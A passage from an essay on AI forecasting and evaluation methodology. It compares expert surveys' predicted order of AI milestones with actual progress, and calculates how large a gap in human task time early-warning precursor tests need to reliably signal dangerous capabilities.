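| 2026 | Show a filmed scene from a new angle (2021); write simple Python programs (2021); transcribe speech (2022); answer open-ended factual questions (2022); answer questions with no settled answer (2022); explain moves in games (2022) | Learn to translate speech from subtitled films; read aloud like a voice actor; play an unfamiliar game like a novice; beat professional testers at all Atari games; outrun the fastest people with a two-legged robot; assemble any Lego set; write a Top 40 song; imitate a particular singer; work out the physical laws of a virtual world |
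| 2036 | | Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text |
| 2046 | | Write a bestselling novel |
| 2051 | | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition |
| 2066 | | Prove new theorems fit for top journals |

Neither Alexander nor Levermore counted pairs, so the following counts are a new calculation from their data and the survey medians. An unreached milestone counts as later than every reached one. The 32 milestones make 496 pairs:

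| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right order | 135 |
| Wrong order | 66 |
| Same forecast date | 67 |
| Both reached in the same year | 18 |
| Neither reached yet | 210 |

The experts correctly ordered 67% of the 201 pairs that test their predictions. The wording of the question made little difference. In pairs of one reached and one unreached milestone, the order was right for 67% of pairs using the dates from the 50% question and for 69% using the estimated chances of success within ten years.

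However, poker and the four milestones at the bottom of the table account for 71 of the 135 correct pairs and none of the wrong ones. Without these five milestones, 64 pairs are in the right order and 66 are in the wrong order. The experts correctly predicted that AI would win at poker before it proved publishable theorems, but their ordering of the milestones in between was no better than chance.

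One reason is that the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, including writing simple Python programs and building a robot that outruns the fastest people. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number that sounds right for a moderately difficult problem rather than working out a forecast.

### What the experts misplaced

The experts expected six milestones in 2026 that AI reached in 2021 or 2022, and eight between 2020 and 2024 that AI had still not reached. Pairs between these two groups make up 48 of the 66 wrong pairs. Levermore likewise concludes that AI advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

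The forecast for history essays was exactly right, but the experts had expected a laundry-folding robot a year and a half earlier and a champion at the catapult game Angry Birds three years earlier. They also expected AI to fold laundry well before it wrote a hit song. It had done neither by June 2023, so the predicted order of these two milestones could not yet be judged.

Laundry fits Moravec's observation that physical skills are harder for machines than they seem, but Angry Birds doesn't, because it requires no robot. Perhaps no well-funded laboratory tried very hard to win at it. Survey respondents predicted what would be feasible, whereas Alexander and Levermore could judge only what laboratories had publicly done. Levermore notes that this probably makes his count of reached milestones too low. Some of the wrong pairs may also reflect what laboratories chose to work on, rather than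 what was hard for AI.

The experts' largest errors may turn out to be in mathematics, which they expected to take AI far longer than laundry or Lego. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Stanford's AI Index concluded in 2026 that leading models match or exceed people in competition mathematics. This makes the 2051 forecast for matching the best Putnam entrants look much too late, though it doesn't establish that AI has matched them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. These are too recent for anyone to have checked whether they meet the theorem milestone, which requires AI to routinely choose and prove results that top journals would publish.

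If AI reaches both mathematical milestones before the other 19 that were unreached in 2023, the count becomes 136 right and 104 wrong, or 57% right. This is only an illustration, because AI has probably reached some of those 19 since then, but it shows how much of the experts' apparent success depended on a few milestones they placed far in the future.

### Experts' order and human difficulty

The experts' order seems to follow human difficulty for the latest milestones, which include writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam and publishing in a top mathematics journal. Very few people can do any of these. The two orders clearly differ for the earliest milestones. The experts expected AI to win the World Series of Poker, which hardly anyone can do, five years before it could recognise an object from a single picture, which small children can do.

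Nobody has timed people on these milestones, but the survey's wording allows a rough comparison by the level of human skill specified. Eight milestones use an ordinary standard, such as a typical listener, a novice player or an average shop employee. Another 15 require AI to match or beat champions, professionals or other experts. By June 2023, AI had reached two of the eight and three of the 15, so its success rate differed little between the two groups.

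A forecaster who expected AI to reach every ordinary standard before any expert one would have been right about 24 pairs and wrong about 22. On the same 46 pairs, the experts were right about 28, wrong about 11, and gave the same date for 7. Their knowledge of AI seems to have helped. However, the sample is small, classifying standards as ordinary or expert requires judgement, and splitting them into two groups discards most of the information that human completion times would provide.

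Much of the experts' advantage here comes from poker and simple factual questions. Both suited the methods of 2016, because AI had just done very well at games and a computer can search the web faster than any human expert. Their knowledge of those methods probably also led the experts to expect too much progress on StarCraft, Atari and Angry Birds. They could not have foreseen from it that a single new method would soon improve many language tasks at once. According to Alexander, ChatGPT alone reached five of the milestones. When one invention reaches that many, the order in which they were expected no longer matters.

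### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Respondents to later surveys had seen more of what AI could do, so they might have corrected these mistakes. In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers expected several milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. But this may partly reflect changes in wording. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out that many of the questions differed between the two surveys, so much of the data is not directly comparable.

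The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions, and respondents gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. The AI program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. AI could already sort unfamiliar images and write simple Python programs by 2021, yet respondents expected both in 2025. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI had reached by June 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

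One defence of the forecasts is that the survey asked about some things AI had already done, so respondents may have assumed that the researchers had a stricter standard in mind. Alexander replies by pointing to five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. AI had not yet reached these when respondents answered, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years. A stricter reading of the milestones might explain part of the error, since a respondent could reasonably doubt that ChatGPT explains moves well in "any" computer game.

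Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the order in which AI reached the milestones. Counting pairs of milestones gives a similar result. The respondents had 61 pairs in the right order, 37 in the wrong order and 28 with the same date, when each of the five ChatGPT milestones and the history essay is paired with each of the 21 milestones still unreached in June 2023. They again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone early, this time putting it first.

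Forecasts for mathematics moved earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027, the same year as for folding laundry, and the date for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Most other dates moved later. The median milestone moved three years later, so respondents in 2022 thought it was only three years closer than respondents had in 2016.

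A larger survey in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, included 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that forecasts for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier than in 2022 and those for 11 moved later. The average change was one year. The survey kept all the old milestones, whether or not AI had reached them. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks checked against 2016 were still later than they had been that year.

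These respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, though this conjecture is perhaps less famous than the problems the survey named.

The 2023 survey also added a task relevant to safety: finding and repairing a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users. Respondents expected AI to do this later than it would fold laundry, assemble Lego or win the Putnam. AI has improved quickly at hacking since then, so a safety tester who waited for AI to fold laundry before testing for this skill would probably have waited too long.

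### A forecast for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours.

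| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| General public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast and accounted for most of the growth experts had expected by December.

The panel's longer-term forecast may also be too slow. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Even at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in about ten months, or by early 2027. METR's estimates for the strongest models are uncertain, so a single result cannot prove the panel wrong.

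LEAP's question tests predictions about the speed of progress, not about the order in which AI will manage different tasks. The experts could put the eight-hour horizon years too late and still be right that AI will reach a three-hour horizon first. An early-warning test would then still trigger before the dangerous ability arrived, but developers would have much less time to act than the forecast suggested.

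## How large a gap in human difficulty an early-warning test needs

An early-warning test relies on the precursor task being easier for AI than the dangerous one. This is more likely when the dangerous task takes people much longer than the precursor. By a published estimate for software tasks, a task that takes people ten times as long as another is still easier for AI about 15% of the time. To be 90% sure of at least six months' warning from a single precursor, a tester would need one that takes people nearly 50 times less time than the dangerous task.

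### The chance of an inversion

Suppose that a task's difficulty for AI is the logarithm of its human completion time plus an error specific to that task:

AI difficulty = ln(human time) + error

The error is positive if the task is harder for AI than its length suggests. Suppose also that the errors of different tasks are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If one task takes people k times as long as another, the difference in AI difficulty averages ln k. Its standard deviation is s√2, because both tasks contribute an error. The chance that the longer task is nevertheless easier for AI is

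chance of inversion = Φ(−ln k / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose s is ln 5, or 1.61, so that a task whose error is one standard deviation above average is as hard for AI as a typical task that takes humans five times as long. For k = 10, ln k is 2.30 and s√2 is 2.28, so the probability of an inversion, in which the longer task is easier for AI, is Φ(−1.01), or 16%. The probability is 38% if the longer task takes twice as long, and 2% if it takes 100 times as long. If AI improves equally on all tasks, it masters the easier one first, so in an inversion it masters the longer task before the shorter one, and the test gives no warning.

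### Estimating the spread

A researcher can estimate s by fitting an item response model to AI results and measuring how far each task's difficulty lies from the value predicted from its human time. This works best if difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and Liu and colleagues found that it roughly does.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted such a model to METR's enlarged set of tasks. One standard deviation of unexplained difficulty was equivalent to a 4.7-fold difference in human time, and two to a 22-fold difference. The calculations below therefore use s = ln 4.7, or 1.55, which is very close to the illustrative value.

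Part of this spread comes from errors in the human times, which Moss treated as exact. In the same logarithmic units, METR puts the standard deviation of these errors at 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks rely on estimates. If the other tasks have two successful baselines each, these errors account for a little over a fifth of the variance. Removing the errors would reduce s to about ln 3.9 and lower the chance of an inversion at a tenfold gap only slightly, from 15% to 12%.

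Using a single value of s also ignores differences between short and long tasks. METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so within that range the chance of an inversion stays near 50% even when one task is ten times as long as the other.

The bell curve is probably also too optimistic for very large gaps, because some errors have nothing to do with difficulty. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have faulty tests. If the same were true of precursor tasks, and AI could pass a faulty test only by luck, a randomly chosen precursor would give no warning about 16% of the time, however short it was.

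### Months of warning

If AI's time horizon doubles every m months, the typical warning is m × log₂ k. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results. With a doubling time of four months and s = ln 4.7, the formulas give:

| Gap in human time | Chance of no warning | Typical warning | Chance of at least six months' warning |
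|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 38% | 4 months | 44% |
| 4-fold | 26% | 8 months | 56% |
| 10-fold | 15% | 13 months | 72% |
| 50-fold | 4% | 23 months | 91% |
| 100-fold | 2% | 27 months | 95% |

A fourfold gap, such as a one-hour precursor for a four-hour dangerous task, gives little protection. The eight-month warning is only the middle of a very wide range, and in about a quarter of cases AI would master the dangerous task before the precursor. Testers also lose some of the warning time before they notice that AI has mastered the precursor, an average of six weeks if they test new models every three months.

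The success rate that triggers the alarm matters even more. Suppose testers wait until AI solves 80% of a set of one-hour tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, so AI would by then already solve about half of tasks that take four to six hours. If a 50% chance of success at the four-hour task is dangerous, the alarm comes too late. Triggering the alarm at 50% or less would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

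Doubling times differ between fields and periods. A fourfold gap gives 14 months of warning at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, but only five months at the 75-day doubling time that Holmes and Schmitt estimated for Project Euler. The pace may also be increasing. Moss found that steady exponential growth and three other curves fit METR's data equally well. In the average forecast, the horizon grows from one month to 125 years of human work in 46 months on the exponential curve, but in 25 months on a quadratic curve, which accelerates. If growth is quadratic, the same gap in human time would give roughly half as much warning.

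Uncertainty about a model's current horizon can also be expressed in months of progress. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop equals about three months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR attributes it mostly to a few machine learning tasks on which the model did very well.

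A precursor is useful only if AI has not mastered it yet. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, that usually means a task longer than 12 hours. For a 90% chance of six months' warning, the dangerous task must be about 47 times as long as the precursor, so it would take a person roughly 560 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so nobody knows whether the formula holds for 560-hour tasks. For a dangerous task that takes people 20 or 30 hours, it may already be too late to choose a precursor by length alone.

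### Several precursors and different domains

A tester who uses several precursor tasks can manage with a smaller gap, since the tasks are unlikely to all be unusually hard for AI. How much this helps depends on what result triggers the warning and on whether human difficulty mispredicts AI performance in the same direction across the tasks. For example, all the tasks in one domain may be easier for AI than their length suggests because AI companies have trained their models heavily on that kind of work.

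These are the chances of getting no warning if the dangerous task takes people ten times as long as each precursor. The assumption that half the variance is shared is only an illustration.

| Precursors | Alarm goes off when AI masters | Errors | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The precursor | Independent | 15% |
| One | The precursor | Half the variance shared with the dangerous task | 7% |
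| Five | Any three | Independent | 9% |
| Five | Any one | Independent | 1% |
| Five | Any one | Half the variance shared among the precursors only | 4% |

An error that the precursor and the dangerous task share cancels out because it makes both easier or both harder. This is a good reason to take the precursor from the same domain. Adding more precursors of the same kind does not remove an error that only the precursors share.

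Sounding the alarm at the first success is the safest rule, but it gives the earliest alarms. AI would typically succeed at the easiest of five precursors about ten months before an average one, so the warning would come about two years before AI mastered the dangerous task. Developers who have to take expensive precautions that early may stop taking the alarm seriously.

If the two tasks come from different domains, a systematic difference can matter far more than the random errors. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A tester might use a one-hour computer-use task as a precursor for a ten-hour software task. For AI, the software task is as hard as a computer-use task of 6 to 15 minutes, so the chance that AI masters the software task before the precursor is between 74% and 85%. A software precursor for a computer-use task ten times as long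 would almost always give a warning, but typically about three years before AI masters the computer-use task.

In some domains, human time barely helps predict AI success. METR found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite this as a case where human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

### From hacking challenges to risk estimates

Some risk researchers already use human difficulty to estimate how dangerous an AI system is. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts to imagine a criminal group that had got into a large company's systems through targeted phishing emails. The experts estimated the group's chance of successfully creating and deploying malware with the help of an AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had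 put this chance at 25% without AI.

The researchers described the model's ability by the hardest Cybench task it could solve. They chose five tasks with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours and showed them to the experts in that order. Each expert made an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and revised it. The table shows averages calculated from the published revised estimates:

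| First-solve time of the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The groups disagreed about what Cybench measures. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard challenges would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated challenges is weak evidence that a model can help with it. There is a similar dispute over whether results on METR's tidy tasks apply to messy work. More Cybench results would not settle the groups' disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task.

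The experts also doubted that the tasks were in order of difficulty. One member of group A gave an estimate of 45% for the second task but 40% for the third. The third had taken the fastest team almost three times as long, but it seemed more tedious than creative. Another expert worried that first-solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. If first-solve time predicts AI difficulty only as well as human time does on METR's tasks, there is a 45% chance that the last task is easier for AI than the one before it. Group A's estimate still rose by 14 percentage points between those two tasks.

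These figures are very rough. Only five experts contributed to the last three rows, and they had 15 minutes for each task. Some said that seeing the tasks in order of first-solve time inclined them to raise their estimate with each task.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also needs a rule for choosing which Cybench task represents a model's ability. One of its methods, labeled "naive", ranks the tasks by first-solve time and assumes that a model scoring 48% solves the 48% with the shortest times and none of the rest. For the Claude 3.5 Sonnet release that averaged 26.5% in the 2024 government tests, this method would put the hardest solved task at 11 minutes, but the model had solved a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

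### Thresholds in hours or skill levels

A threshold can also specify the skill level needed to do the task. AISI's levels, for instance, run from apprentice to expert. The draft rules for Terminal-Bench 3 combine skill with time, rejecting a task as too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days, but they are meant to choose benchmark tasks rather than detect danger. Bercovich considers human difficulty a reasonable starting point but thinks trials with AI models are the best check.

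A threshold such as "AI can do a week of expert work" needs a success rate. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon and both double every four months, AI reaches the threshold about nine months earlier at 50% success than at 80%. The threshold also needs to specify the domain and whether the expert already knows the project, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same work.

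### Better predictors than time alone

A tester can also reduce the necessary gap by predicting AI difficulty more accurately. METR's messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length left unexplained. If the score removed the same share of the variance in AI difficulty, the chance of an inversion at a tenfold gap would fall from 15% to 11%. The real improvement may be smaller because of how METR chose the score's features.

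Other researchers predict difficulty from the text and code of a task. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used 54 features to predict whether an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B would solve each of 45,769 software tasks. The most important features were the number of separate places the correct solution changes and the size of the project. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.863, so about 86% of the time, a randomly chosen task the agent solved had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen task it failed.

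This is a strong result, but it may be weaker for unfamiliar projects. Al-Haque and Johnson divided their data by task, so many projects probably appeared in both the training and test data. The features do not include human time, so the result does not show how much adding it would help. A tester would also need a correct solution to the dangerous task to count the places the solution changes.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) use item response theory to estimate task difficulties from the results of many agents. They then train a simple linear model to predict these difficulties from each task's description, solution, tests and surrounding code. A language model also rates each task on 15 aspects, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. To estimate an agent's chance of success on a new task, they compare the task's predicted difficulty with the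 agent's known ability.

On four coding benchmarks, this predicted results on new tasks significantly better than assuming that an agent succeeds at its average rate on every task. That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores all differences between tasks. A prediction based on human time would be harder to beat.

A more general approach is to describe each task by the abilities it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a test collection that rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Eleven scales cover thinking skills and five cover knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and its "volume", which *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) defines as proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.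 Because human time is only one of the 18 scales, ADeLe is well suited to measuring how much the other 17 improve predictions of AI success. However, its questions are all text, so the results might not apply to agents that have to work for hours.

Earlier AI systems' results on the same tasks are the most direct evidence of how hard those tasks are for AI. If current models sometimes solve a precursor, their success rate shows whether it is unusually hard for its length. The only remaining error is then in the estimated difficulty of the dangerous task, which reduces the chance of an inversion at a tenfold gap from 15% to about 7%.

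*CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which each tried 250 security tasks four times. Under this model, even the strongest agent has less than a 50% chance of success on 66 of the tasks. Testers can use such results to rank the difficulty of tasks that an agent has solved once or twice, and the easiest of these make good precursors. But for a dangerous task that no agent has solved, testers still need human time or other features of the task to judge how far AI is from solving it.
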